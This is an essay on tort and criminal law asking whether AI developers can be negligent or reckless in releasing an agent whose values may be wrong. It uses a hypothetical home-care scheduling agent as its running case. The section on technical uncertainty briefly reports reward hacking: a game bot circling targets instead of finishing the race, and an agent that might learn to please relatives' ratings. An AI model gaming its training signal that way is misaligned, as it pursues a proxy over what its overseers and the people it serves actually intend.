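# Negligence and recklessness liability for AI developers when a system's values may be wrong

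## The question and the legal terms it uses

Common-law systems use the standards of negligence and recklessness to judge people who endanger others without meaning to hurt them. A person is negligent if he fails to take the care that a reasonable person would take against a foreseeable risk, whether or not he noticed the risk. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Courts mostly apply these standards to physical dangers, such as a speeding car or a machine without a guard.

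AI developers can create a less familiar danger by releasing a system without knowing whether the values it acts on are the ones they intended, the ones its users want, or morally right ones. Every such system has a value specification, which is whatever determines what it aims at and how it weighs competing goals, such as written rules, training objectives, or reward signals. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether negligence and recklessness can apply to the developer at the point of release, before anyone has been harmed. Most of the relevant law is American. In the United States, tort law, the law on remedies for wrongful harm, is mainly state law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes how state judges developed much of it case by case.

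### The home-care agent

In a hypothetical case, a developer sells an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) to companies that look after elderly people at home. The agent decides when and how often a carer visits each client, and it can send a carer even when the client has declined the visit. One client is 84, lives alone, has fallen once, and does not want anyone in the house before noon. With more visits, someone will find her sooner if she falls again, but a near-stranger will also enter her home against her wishes on more mornings. The agent has been on the market for three months, and nobody has yet been harmed.

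Real developers give their systems similar instructions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic intends for its Claude models, tells the model to respect a user's right to make decisions within her own life and to give weight to her long-term flourishing. It leaves the balance between the two to the model's judgment.

An agent that schedules visits needs something like an exchange rate, written or unwritten, for how many unwelcome visits to accept for each fall found in time. Suppose the developer intends the rate to be twenty. The agent should then override a refusal only when the chance of finding the client on the floor is above one in twenty. The developer may be uncertain about this rate for technical, preference-related or moral reasons.

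Technical uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the agent follows its specification. The developer meant twenty, but the trained agent may behave as if the rate were two hundred and send a carer whenever the chance of a fall is above one in two hundred. Training can produce this gap without anyone intending it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes a bot built to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which never finished the course because it could run up its score by circling through targets along the way. If the home-care agent's training rewarded it for good ratings from relatives, it might learn that anxious relatives like visits. Askell and colleagues likewise acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, and that a given version could turn out to have "harmful values or mistaken views".

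Preference uncertainty is about whether the specification matches what the clients want. The agent may keep to twenty when most clients, if asked, would have said five. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes how the company has revised its published rules for model behaviour as it learned more about user preferences, which implies that earlier versions missed some of them. A single rate also cannot suit everybody. Clatterbuck and colleagues make this point about attitudes to risk, arguing that some users will get an agent bolder or more cautious than they are, whether one system serves many users or users choose from a menu of systems.

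Moral uncertainty can remain after the other two kinds have been resolved. Suppose tests show that the agent applies a rate of twenty exactly, and every client, relative and care company approves of that rate. Twenty may still be wrong. Clients who have spent a lifetime trying not to be a nuisance may accept intrusions that nobody should impose on them. Or the error may run the other way, and no number of undisturbed mornings may justify leaving someone on a kitchen floor overnight. Askell and colleagues expect that some of their own thinking may come to look "deeply wrong in retrospect", and they don't limit this to technical mistakes.

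The developer can reduce technical uncertainty by testing the agent and preference uncertainty by asking the clients. Neither method settles the moral question, which is one reason to doubt that the law can treat moral risk like physical risk. Errors of different kinds can also offset each other. For example, an agent that departs from a bad specification may treat its clients better than one that follows it.

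### What a negligence claim must contain

A negligence claim has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, report that every American state uses these elements, with perhaps two exceptions. They objected to a draft restatement of tort law that left duty out of its basic provision on negligence. That draft still made liability depend on physical harm.

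The defendant would be the developer or the care company. The agent could not be sued, because tort law treats AI systems as objects. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares AI systems to dogs, which can injure people but cannot be held legally responsible.

The client's position on duty of care is fairly strong. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the case on which later negligence law built, where the court held that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning those so closely and directly affected by an act that the person acting ought to have them in mind. The duty does not depend on a contract. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, and AI developers are no exception. If the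 84-year-old breaks a hip, it should not matter that she never signed anything with the developer. Her position is weaker if the harm is distress at unwanted company, because the duties that protect people from emotional harm are more limited than those that protect their bodies and property.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, lists ways the maker of an AI system might do this, including errors the developer could have detected, inadequate warnings, and failure to keep the system's knowledge up to date. He also cites a standard handbook of American tort law, which holds that breach depends on conduct and that a bad state of mind is neither necessary nor sufficient. A developer who sincerely believed that the home-care agent was kind to old people could therefore still be in breach. Clatterbuck and colleagues,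 writing about moral rather than legal duties, hold that developers must test agents extensively before release because autonomous behaviour is hard to predict. It is harder to say how much testing is enough, or how to measure care in the choice of values.

Causation has two parts. The claimant must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that the two are closely enough linked, which usually means that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen that kind of injury. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that the second part is a serious obstacle to claims against developers of AI agents, because the developer cannot predict which error a model will produce from a novel input, and the user cannot predict which steps an agent will choose to carry out a vague instruction. By contrast, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that accountability for AI systems in cars, hospitals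 and homes raises problems similar in kind to those courts have handled for centuries, and that negligence and products liability already supply the basic tools.

For the home-care agent, the relaxed view seems closer to the truth, at least on foreseeability. Anyone who builds an agent to trade visits against privacy can foresee that a bad trade will leave somebody lying on the floor, even if nobody can predict which client will fall or when. *Acting with AI* accepts that general foreseeability of this kind helps to establish a duty of care. Its main concern is how to divide fault when several parties contributed to the outcome. That problem does arise here, because the care company may have chosen the settings and a relative may have asked for fewer visits. Kingston observes that causation is hard to prove when a system only recommends an action, since somebody else must then decide to take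 it, and much easier to prove when the system acts. That difficulty is absent here because the home-care agent sends the carer itself.

The last element is damage, which means the claimant must have suffered an injury that the law recognises, ordinarily to her person or property. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss. In the home-care case nobody has suffered a recognised injury, so under the orthodox rule, known as the harm requirement, a negligence claim brought today would fail however careless the developer had been.

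Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm it caused even if it took all due care. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of storing explosives in populated areas, and some states apply a partly strict standard to defective products. The claimant must still prove harm but does not have to prove carelessness.

### Bad brakes and the Model Penal Code

Clatterbuck and colleagues use a car to explain the difference between negligence and recklessness. A driver who has never had his brakes checked is negligent, while a driver who knows his brakes are bad and takes the car out anyway is reckless. The two may be equally dangerous to a pedestrian, but they differ in their awareness of the risk. A home-care developer that never checked how its agent responds to a refused visit would resemble the negligent driver. If another developer's tests showed the agent overriding refusals at ten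 times the intended rate, and it released the agent anyway, it would resemble the reckless one.

Criminal law has more exact definitions. Many American lawyers take theirs from the *Model Penal Code*, a model for legislatures that is not itself in force anywhere. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that its drafters wanted to replace loose older words such as "maliciously" with four defined mental states. From most to least culpable, these are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence.

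Under the Code, a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". He acts negligently when he should be aware of such a risk and is not. For recklessness, disregarding the risk must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. For negligence, failing to perceive the risk must be a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take.

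Recklessness requires a risk that is "unjustifiable" as well as "substantial". Hawaii's criminal code follows the model code on this point, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the model code's reporter, who explained that a person, such as a surgeon, may create even a substantial risk without recklessness if he seeks to serve a proper purpose. Similarly, a developer is not reckless merely for knowing that some home-care clients will fall between visits under any schedule that leaves them a private life. A prosecutor would have to show that the risk was too large for the good the agent does, and that releasing the agent anyway was a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct.

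The gross-deviation threshold also means that "negligence" has different meanings in criminal and civil law. Open Casebook notes that the Model Penal Code and many jurisdictions require more for criminal negligence than for civil negligence, because punishing people for what they should have noticed, rather than what they did notice, can be unjust. A developer might therefore be careless enough to owe damages but not to be convicted. Often a prosecutor could not rely on negligence at all, because the Code's default is to require at least recklessness when a criminal statute names no mental state.

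The Code's definitions of recklessness and negligence apply to the elements of a particular offence. They do not make either one a crime in itself, so a prosecutor must first find a statute that forbids what the developer did. If there is one, being a company does not necessarily protect the developer, because the Code counts corporations as persons where relevant.

### Who can act against a developer

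An injured client, a regulator and a prosecutor can pursue different things.

| Route | Who brings it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Private claim | The injured person | Compensation and, in exceptional cases, punitive damages (money beyond compensation, to punish or deter) |
| Regulatory action | A public agency, under powers that a legislature gave it | Compliance with safety standards or licence conditions, and fines for breaking them |
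| Criminal charge | A prosecutor, on behalf of the state | A conviction, with a fine or, for individuals, imprisonment |

The routes also differ in when they become available. Compensation requires a loss. In the Congressional Research Service's example, a defendant who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to property may have to pay its owner $3,000. A developer whose agent has injured nobody therefore owes no compensation. Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish this from the public routes, in which a legislature or agency can set safety practices in advance. Officials can then fine a company for ignoring them, or in egregious cases prosecutors can bring charges, whether or not anyone has been injured. The public routes require an existing rule, whereas the general duty of care covers new activities by default. For criminal charges, Kingston notes, the prosecution must also normally prove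 both a forbidden act or omission and a guilty state of mind.

### Four views and three disputes

Few writers have directly addressed whether AI developers should be liable for risks that have not caused harm, and much of the argument comes from tort theory and moral philosophy written about drivers, doctors and factories. This work suggests four views of the home-care developer's case. The first is that there is no liability without harm, so the developer owes nobody anything until a client is injured. The second is that creating an unreasonable risk wrongs the people exposed to it, even if no harm follows. The third is that courts should wait for an injury and then use punitive damages to charge the developer for the risk it imposed on everyone else. The fourth is that regulators and prosecutors should deal with the risk, since they could act against a dangerous release before it hurts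 anyone.

The choice among these views depends on three disputes. The first is whether moral risk, the chance that an act is wrong because the moral view behind it is mistaken, is similar enough to physical risk for the same rules to govern both. The second is whether a client whose mornings depend on a system with the wrong values has already suffered an injury, even though she has not fallen and may never find out. The third is what a careful developer would do about values that nobody can prove right, and what would count as consciously disregarding that doubt.

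## The view that there is no liability without harm

Judge Frank Easterbrook summarized the orthodox rule as "No injury, no tort" in a 2002 case about Bridgestone/Firestone tyres. In *Negligence Without Harm* (2023), Adar and Perry call the harm requirement one of the most fundamental tenets of negligence law, but they argue against it. Some defenders of the requirement argue that tort law has no place for incomplete wrongs, and others that a person who merely faces a risk has lost nothing.

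### Why there is no attempted negligence

Criminal law punishes some wrongs that the offender never completed, known as inchoate offences. A man who shoots at his neighbour and misses, for example, has committed attempted murder. If tort law worked the same way, a developer that put its clients at unreasonable risk could be liable for something like attempted negligence, even if none of them was harmed.

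Goldberg and Zipursky (2002), in *Unrealized Torts*, argue that there are no inchoate torts. They were writing about people who faced a heightened risk of illness through someone else's carelessness but had no symptoms yet. In their view, no one can be liable to a claimant unless she establishes a realised wrong.

A claimant might accept that tort law requires harm but argue that the heightened risk is itself the harm. On this view, if her chance of lying injured overnight rose from one in a thousand to one in a hundred when the agent took over her schedule, the tort is already complete. Goldberg and Zipursky reject this argument because negligence law requires people to take care not to cause injuries and imposes no separate duty to avoid creating risks of injury. A developer that tests its agent badly has failed to take care, but it has not yet injured the client, which is what the duty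 exists to prevent.

This second argument does not depend on risk being harmless. In a passage that Scheuerman quotes in *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, Goldberg and Zipursky assume that a person at heightened risk has lost some welfare. They can grant that the client is worse off and still deny that she has a claim. Negligence law leaves people to bear many losses that others carelessly cause, including much purely financial loss.

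They argue that claims for fear of future injury, if they should succeed at all, should succeed only where the fear comes from an objective threat of physical harm or disease. They see such claims as close relatives of the old tort of assault. A client who learned that the agent was leaving people on the floor and became afraid of it might therefore have a claim, but one who never heard of the flaw would not.

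### Recourse and deterrence

Goldberg and Zipursky explain the absence of inchoate torts by treating tort as a law of civil recourse, which gives the victim of a wrong a way to act against the wrongdoer. On this theory, the state lets her sue because she has a grievance of her own, not because it needs her help in policing careless companies. Until the wrong is complete, nobody has the grievance that would justify a lawsuit. A prosecutor, by contrast, acts for the public, which has reason to stop people from shooting at their neighbours whether or not they hit them. Attempted murder can therefore be a crime on this theory even though attempted negligence is not a tort.

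Deterrence theorists find the rule harder to justify. They hold that liability exists to make carelessness expensive, so that people take precautions worth their cost. The home-care developer decides how much to test before release, when it can control the risk but cannot know which clients will fall. If liability is meant to influence that decision, it seems arbitrary to make payment depend on what happens afterwards.

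Scheuerman also defends the rule on deterrence grounds. She argues that manufacturers already have enough reason to be careful because they must pay for the injuries that do occur. She cites a calculation in Easterbrook's tyre opinion, in which a manufacturer sells 1,000 widgets and an avoidable defect makes 1 per cent of them fail, at a cost of $50,000 each. The ten buyers who suffer losses can recover $500,000 in total. If the other 990 can also sue, on the ground that each widget carried an expected loss of $500 and was worth that much less, they collect another $495,000. The manufacturer then pays $995,000 for a defect that did $500,000 of damage, and will spend too much on avoiding future defects.

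The calculation is a good argument against compensating both risk and injury, but it does not show that compensating injury is better than compensating risk. If all 1,000 buyers collected $500 and nobody collected more when a widget failed, the manufacturer would still pay $500,000 and have the same incentive to fix the defect. The objection to this scheme is that ten people would each get $500 for a loss of $50,000. Scheuerman also makes this objection, but it concerns what victims should receive and has little to do with deterrence. Deterrence theory therefore gives no strong reason to prefer the actual rule to a system that charges for risk alone, whereas recourse theory does.

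Scheuerman's argument also depends on injured people suing often enough. She concedes that liability for risk could help if the present system deters too little, and there is reason to suspect that it does in the home-care case. When an 84-year-old falls at night, her family may blame her age and never ask why nobody came. But Scheuerman also cites an experiment by Jonathan Cardi and two colleagues in which the threat of tort liability had no statistically significant effect on how willing people were to take risks. If that result holds for companies, deterrence is a weak argument for either rule.

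A more practical reason to wait for an injury is that it supplies evidence. In 2010, after heavy press coverage of Toyotas that seemed to accelerate by themselves, owners filed more than 200 cases, many on behalf of people whose cars had never done so. Federal investigators later concluded that the most common cause was drivers pressing the wrong pedal. Scheuerman reports that the investigators found six complaints, out of about 3,000, in which the vehicle appeared to be at fault. The alarm had some basis, since Toyota recalled millions of cars over floor mats and sticking pedals, but a court that awarded damages at its height would mostly have compensated owners for a defect that did not exist.

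Suspicions about an AI system's values could spread in the same way, from a few odd schedules and an alarming headline. The comparison is weaker when the developer has its own good evidence of a problem. If its tests already show the agent overriding refusals at ten times the intended rate, a court can tell that something is wrong even if no one has been injured.

### Whether risk sets back an interest

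Scheuerman goes further than Goldberg and Zipursky and argues that exposure to risk is not a harm at all. She uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's definition, under which a person is harmed when something sets back one of her interests, leaving her worse off than she would have been. Everyone has an interest in physical health, so under this definition risk alone would harm that interest only if it made someone's health worse.

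Her answer relies on treating a risk as a frequency. Suppose that 1,000 elderly people use the home-care agent and that ten of them will be injured because of it. Each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of injury only in the sense that she belongs to a group in which one in a hundred will be hurt. The other 990 will be no worse off than they would have been without the agent. Scheuerman follows the legal philosopher Stephen Perry in concluding that people speak of risk as harm only because they are ignorant of causes. An observer with complete knowledge could say whether the agent will injure each client. Perry allows a possible exception for fundamentally random processes, such as the decay of a uranium atom, but Scheuerman agrees with him that events in the human body are not like that.

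She supports this view by considering the damages a court would have to award. If a defect gives each car a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would cost $10 million, the court would have to award each owner $10 for the risk. Nearly all the owners would never crash, and they would end up $10 better off for having driven a defective car.

Claire Finkelstein, whom Scheuerman treats as her main opponent here, gives the example of an airline that maintains its planes carelessly. One of the two engines on your flight fails in the air, and you find out only after landing. Finkelstein thinks you were worse off than passengers on a sound plane. Scheuerman replies that you arrived in the same condition as they did. You may have suffered an emotional setback if the news upsets you, but some of your fellow passengers may simply be glad to be alive.

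The reply is convincing about a flight that has landed, but less convincing about a client who is still living with the agent, because nobody can yet say whether she is one of the ten. Scheuerman would answer that there is still a fact of the matter, which is true but does not help the client plan. If the client buys an alarm pendant to protect herself, she has lost money, and Scheuerman's treatment of property suggests that this is a real loss. In one of Scheuerman's examples, a man has to sell his house for $80,000 instead of $100,000 because an inspector finds that its pipe valves have a 0.1 per cent failure rate. Scheuerman accepts that the lower price harms him even if the pipes never leak, but until he sells, the possibility of a lower price is only another risk.

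Scheuerman limits her policy arguments to what she calls private risks, such as those from cars and wood stoves, which are local and largely under the control of the person who bears them. She leaves open whether private lawsuits should regulate public risks, which come from central or mass production, spread widely, and are mostly outside the control of the people exposed. The home-care agent looks more like a public risk, because one developer's system makes decisions for every client, and an 84-year-old client cannot inspect it or get it serviced. Her claim that risk is not harm applies to the agent as well as to a car, but her policy arguments against liability may not apply to the agent.

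### How courts apply the rule

According to Scheuerman, most American courts reject claims by people whose products have not yet failed, but struggle to say why. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Metro-North Commuter Railroad Co. v. Buckley* (1997) is an unusually clear example of negligence without present harm. Michael Buckley was a pipefitter whose job exposed him to asbestos for about an hour of each working day from 1985 to 1988. The railroad conceded negligence, but Buckley had no symptoms. One of his experts put his added risk of death from cancer or another asbestos-related disease at 1 to 5 per cent, and another at 1 to 3 per cent.

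Buckley sued under a federal statute that lets railroad workers recover for injuries caused by their employer's negligence. He sought damages for emotional distress and for the cost of future check-ups, not for the risk itself. The Court held that he could not recover for distress unless he showed symptoms of a disease. It also refused him a lump sum for the check-ups, though it left open more limited ways of paying for medical monitoring.

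The majority's reasons were largely practical. Judges and juries would find it hard to tell serious distress from trivial or exaggerated distress. There were also many possible claimants, since by one estimate 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work. The Court also asked whether paying people immediately for fear would leave less money for those who later became ill. Buckley wanted $950 a year for 36 years of check-ups, or $34,200 in all, while one group of asbestos manufacturers had been settling claims by people with actual injuries for about $12,500 on average. An AI developer with millions of users could present the same difficulty, because a flaw in one model may put all of them at slightly higher risk at once.

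Baroness Hale raised a related worry in *Gregg v Scott*, a 2005 House of Lords case that Scheuerman cites, about compensating people for lost chances as well as for proven injuries. A claimant who could prove that the defendant caused the injury would recover full damages, and one who could not would still recover something, so defendants would almost always have to pay.

Some American courts have nevertheless made exceptions. In *Lloyd v. General Motors*, decided by Maryland's highest court in 2007, car owners alleged that their front seats could collapse backwards in a rear-end collision. The class excluded anyone injured by a collapsing seat. The court allowed a claim for the cost of replacing the seats because the alleged defect created a substantial and unreasonable risk of death or personal injury. It would accept a lower probability of injury when the possible injury was more severe.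 It wanted manufacturers to correct dangerous products "before tragedy results". Scheuerman regards the decision as a mistake, but it shows that states differ on the harm requirement.

Claims in federal court also face a constitutional barrier, which the U.S. Supreme Court made more explicit in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, sold a service that compared consumers' names with a Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The service compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of law-abiding people. Sergio Ramirez learned of his alert when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of a class of 8,185 people under a statute that requires agencies to use reasonable procedures to keep credit files accurate.

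TransUnion had sent outside businesses misleading reports about 1,853 members of the class, including Ramirez. The Court held that these people had suffered a concrete harm to their reputations and so had standing, the right to bring this claim in federal court. By five votes to four, it held that the other 6,332 lacked standing because their alerts had stayed in the company's own files during the period in question. The majority compared such an alert to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer. The four dissenters would have let the whole class sue.

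The 6,332 class members argued that TransUnion might have sent out their files at any moment. The Court said that a person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may seek an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. That person cannot claim damages, however, unless exposure to the risk causes some separate harm. The Court gave the example of a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If he never hits her, she has no claim for damages. The Court left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could count as such a harm, because the 6,332 had not shown that they knew about the alerts.

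*TransUnion* limits Congress's power to remove the harm requirement, though it does not define negligence. The statute in that case let consumers claim fixed sums without proving a financial loss, but the Court held that unharmed consumers still could not sue in federal court. If Congress passed a law entitling every user to $500 from any developer that released an AI system carelessly, unharmed users could not collect it in federal court either. The home-care client could more easily seek an injunction against the developer, but would still need a legal ground for it. Goldberg and Zipursky similarly treat medical monitoring as relief that a court can order before a tort is complete.

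### The home-care agent under the rule

The three kinds of uncertainty in the home-care case lead to different results under the harm requirement.

Suppose, as an example of the technical kind of error, that the developer intends a rate of twenty but training produces an agent that behaves as if the rate were two. A client has declined a visit, and the agent puts the chance that she is on the floor at one in ten. The intended agent would send a carer, because its threshold is one in twenty. This agent sends one only if the chance is above one in two, so nobody comes. The client has no claim if she is asleep in bed, but if she is on the kitchen floor and her condition gets worse over the next eight hours, she has an ordinary negligence claim for that deterioration. The technical error helps her to prove causation, since the records would show that the intended agent would have sent someone.

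If the agent errs just as far in the other direction and behaves as if the rate were two hundred, its clients get many more unwanted visits. They may be angry or humiliated, but distress alone rarely supports a negligence claim. The test the Court applied in *Buckley*, which it described as mirroring the law of many states, requires a physical impact or an immediate risk of physical harm. A friendly visit from a carer who has a key involves neither. The developer could continue for years without owing anyone damages for negligence, although a client might have a better claim in a tort such as trespass, which needs no proof of damage. The harm requirement therefore leaves a developer more exposed to negligence claims when its agent neglects people than when it intrudes on them.

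The harm requirement has a similar effect when the uncertainty is about preferences. If the agent applies twenty when most clients would have said five, it overrides refusals that they wanted it to respect, but the harm requirement defeats their claim. The care company that bought the agent might complain, like the car owners in *Lloyd*, that it paid for something it now has to fix, but the clients bought nothing. A client who would have chosen fifty would have wanted a carer whenever the chance of a fall was above one in fifty, but the agent leaves her alone at one in thirty. If she is injured as a result, she meets the harm requirement and must then show that a reasonable developer would have asked her.

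In the case of moral uncertainty, the agent applies a rate of twenty, and everyone approves of it. If the morally right rate was a hundred, some people will lie on the floor for longer than they should have and suffer injuries that any court would recognise. The dispute will then be over whether it was careless to choose a rate that nobody had objected to. If the right rate was five, the developer has wronged its clients by intruding on them too often, and no accident will ever reveal it.

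TransUnion's lawyers argued that time eventually shows whether a risk has turned into harm. That is reasonable for a defect like faulty brakes. But if the mistake is about how much an old woman's privacy is worth, there may be no later event that would show harm. The harm requirement then prevents the claim from ever arising, rather than just delaying it. Defenders of the requirement could accept this result and say that negligence law protects people from injury, not from other people's mistaken moral views.

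### Two careless developers, one of them unlucky

The hardest case for the orthodox rule involves two developers that behave identically. They release agents with the same flaw, after the same inadequate tests, to the same number of clients. One of the first developer's clients falls on a night when the agent wrongly withholds a visit, and she never walks again. None of the second developer's clients falls on such a night. The developers differ only in luck, but the first may owe a very large sum while the second owes nothing.

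Scheuerman compares Mary's Toyota and Bill's Audi, which have the same defect that can make them accelerate without warning. Mary's car does so and crashes, while Bill's never does. Scheuerman says that under corrective justice, the theory that tort law requires people to repair the losses they wrongfully cause, Toyota has to compensate Mary for her loss. Audi may have been just as careless, but it owes Bill nothing because he has suffered no loss. Recourse theorists can reach the same result by saying that Mary was wronged and Bill was not.

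Defenders of this view reply that tort liability decides who bears a loss rather than grading conduct, so two equally blameworthy developers can owe different amounts. When one developer's carelessness injures a client, someone has to bear her loss, and the developer is a better candidate than she is. If the other developer was just as careless but injured no one, there is no such loss to reassign. If that developer deserves a penalty, on this view, a public agency should impose it.

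How much luck matters also depends on the number of clients. Suppose the flaw injures one client in a thousand each year, and the injuries are independent. A developer with 200 clients has about an 82 per cent chance of injuring no one in a year. A developer with 20,000 clients should expect about twenty injuries, and its chance of causing none is less than one in a hundred million. So when injuries are common and the company is large, liability for harm comes close to liability for risk. The objection still applies to small developers, and to large ones whose systems carry a slight chance of a single disaster.

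The defenders' answer also assumes that the second developer's clients have no grievance. One of them might learn that for three months the agent would have left her on the floor if she had fallen, and that the developer had not thought her safety worth a week of testing. She could reasonably feel that the developer had wronged her, even if she never fell. If she is right, a theory that wronged people should have recourse provides some reason to extend it to her.

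## The view that creating an unreasonable risk is itself a wrong

There are two ways to give a claim to a client whom a careless developer endangered but did not hurt. One is to count the risk as a kind of harm, which satisfies the harm requirement and lets a court compensate her in the ordinary way. The other is to abolish the requirement and let her sue over the careless conduct. Creating the risk is then only a wrong, with no harm to compensate, so the court has to order something else, such as a change to the agent.

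### Risk as a kind of harm

Claire Finkelstein, whose airline passenger example Scheuerman disputes, argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposing a person to a risk harms her whether or not the feared injury follows. Adar and Perry cite her article when they describe a broad theory that would let courts compensate any wrongful increase in risk, with damages equal to the added probability of the injury multiplied by its size. They report that courts have not adopted this theory, and they call it "highly dubious." Its supporters have to explain what a person has lost if the danger passes and she never hears of it.

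The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that putting a person at risk takes away some of her options. Kenneth Simons explains the argument in a 2018 review of Oberdiek's book *Imposing Risk* for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work. When a driver weaves through traffic, a small turn of the wheel by someone nearby could be catastrophic, so the other driver has fewer safe choices even if he never notices the danger. Oberdiek compares this to laying a trap, which takes away the option of stepping in that spot. According to *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, he builds on Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person needs enough options from which to plan her life. On this view, a risk harms her if it leaves her with too few safe options.

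The home-care client may bathe alone because she assumes someone will come if she slips. If the agent would not send anyone, bathing alone is more dangerous than she thinks, and on Oberdiek's account she has already lost a safe option. An earlier Jotwell review (2013) of one of Oberdiek's articles objects that risk "limits" options only metaphorically. The client can still take the bath, and if she doesn't slip, it will be as good as it would have been with a sound agent.

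Simons points out that a large risk may remove few options. In one of his examples, a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. It could cause fatal bleeding at any time, whatever the patient does, so it doesn't make any of the patient's choices less safe than the others. In another, a man is sitting in a chair. A gunshot that will kill him only if he keeps still removes one option, while a device that will kill him if he moves removes every option but one. If he means to stay in the chair, the gunshot is the greater threat, though Oberdiek's account seems to imply the opposite. Similarly, a bedridden home-care client has few choices for the agent to make unsafe, yet a missed visit may endanger her more than anyone else.

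Al-Obaidi (2026), in *Infliction of Precarity*, relies on vulnerability instead. The title names a proposed tort, and Bnefsi (2023), in *Ways to Reform the Law*, had already used that name for wrongful risk-taking. The injury would be to the claimant's dignity, particularly her interest in keeping her capabilities and opportunities secure from "persistent and escalated vulnerability to harm". This covers the bedridden client, who is more vulnerable whatever she chooses to do. How vulnerable a person has to be is less clear. Al-Obaidi would allow a claim only where the risk is unjustified, but a court would still have to decide whether three months with a flawed agent was long enough to qualify.

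*Tortious Toxics* (Heinzerling and Hoffman, 2001) proposes a similar tort for people exposed to toxic substances who are not yet ill. It compares the injury to battery, assault and trespass, and would no longer make recovery depend on a numerical probability of disease. Much of its evidence comes from psychological and sociological research on the dread people feel after such exposure, so it supports a client's claim more strongly if the client has learned of the flaw.

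A court that compensates risk also needs to know how large the risk was. Oberdiek measures it from the evidence that a reasonable person would have gathered before acting, not from the viewpoint of Scheuerman's all-knowing observer. He adds that the person imposing the risk must use its gravest description. A mine owner, for example, must consider the danger to miners, not just the lower danger to everyone living in coal country. The home-care developer would likewise have to consider the risk to clients over 80 who have already fallen, not just the average for all its clients. Simons asks where this should stop, since inattentive miners and miners in poor health face even higher risks.

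### Dropping the harm requirement

Adar and Perry think it is a mistake to stretch the idea of harm to include risk, since a risk is a possibility rather than something that has happened. They would instead let a person sue whenever someone who owes her a duty of care exposes her to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk. She would still need an injury to get compensation, but she could ask for other remedies without one. They defend this reform as coherent, fair and efficient.

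The coherence argument is that negligence law contradicts itself. A claimant must prove that the defendant breached a duty, and the breach has to come before the injury it causes. On Adar and Perry's reading, the defendant has therefore already committed a legal wrong when he acts carelessly, yet the harm requirement treats the wrong as incomplete. They find this conflict in both opinions in the American case *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928), because the breach precedes the injury under either account of duty. Chief Judge Cardozo held that a careless defendant must have violated the claimant's own right. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to society as a whole.

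Lawmakers could instead remove the conflict by abolishing the duty of care, but Adar and Perry reject this because people would then be free to act carelessly as long as they paid for any accidents. Abolishing the harm requirement would let people sue for negligence without proving any loss, as they already can for trespass, battery, false imprisonment and breach of contract.

Goldberg and Zipursky avoid the contradiction by describing the duty as a duty to take care not to cause injuries. Adar and Perry reply that negligence law has never imposed an absolute duty to avoid causing harm, so the duty can only be to keep risks at a reasonable level. But a rule can have two conditions. A ban on drunk driving does not apply to someone who is drunk at home, and a ban on carelessly injuring people need not apply to someone who is careless but injures nobody. The coherence argument therefore shows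 only that courts could treat carelessness as a complete wrong.

The fairness argument depends less on how lawyers define the duty. Its premise is that people are entitled to equal freedom and equal safety. Someone who exposes another person to an unreasonable risk takes more freedom than he is due and leaves her with less safety than she is due. Adar and Perry consider this disrespectful even if he does not notice the risk and she never finds out about it. They add that a risk can affect people before it causes an injury. It may frighten them, make them pay for precautions, raise their insurance premiums, or keep them from going out, as when others refuse to wear masks in a pandemic. But they think the risk also wrongs a client who notices none of these effects. On their view, two equally careless developers wrong their clients in the same way, and a client who is injured has a further claim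 for the injury.

The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib argues that only an injury singles out the claimant from everyone else who faced the same risk. Adar and Perry answer that the duty of care already does this, because it links the defendant to particular people. Their answer is more convincing for the home-care agent than for a speeding driver, since care companies keep lists of the people whose visits the agent schedules. Heidi Hurd objects that a risk is only a calculation about the future, so creating one cannot be a wrongful act. Adar and Perry reply that the wrongful act is the defendant's contribution to a real threat, which the claimant would have to prove.

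A more practical objection is that almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm (2016) discusses the worry that a right against risk would rule out ordinary activities. Goldberg and Zipursky want a "buffer zone" in which people can act without fear of being sued. Adar and Perry reply that the standard of care already balances freedom against safety, so people don't need extra freedom to be unreasonable. Oberdiek would permit any risk that nobody could reasonably reject after considering all activities with a similar balance of risks and benefits. He suggests that even Amish farmers who reject modern transport have reason to accept a principle that lets people take comparable risks.

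These replies work best when people can tell in advance what is reasonable, as drivers usually can. A developer has much less guidance when it has to decide how many unwelcome visits to accept for each fall found in time. It could make an honest mistake about the standard of care, and the buffer would protect it from lawsuits until the mistake hurt someone.

### A risk-based award in numbers

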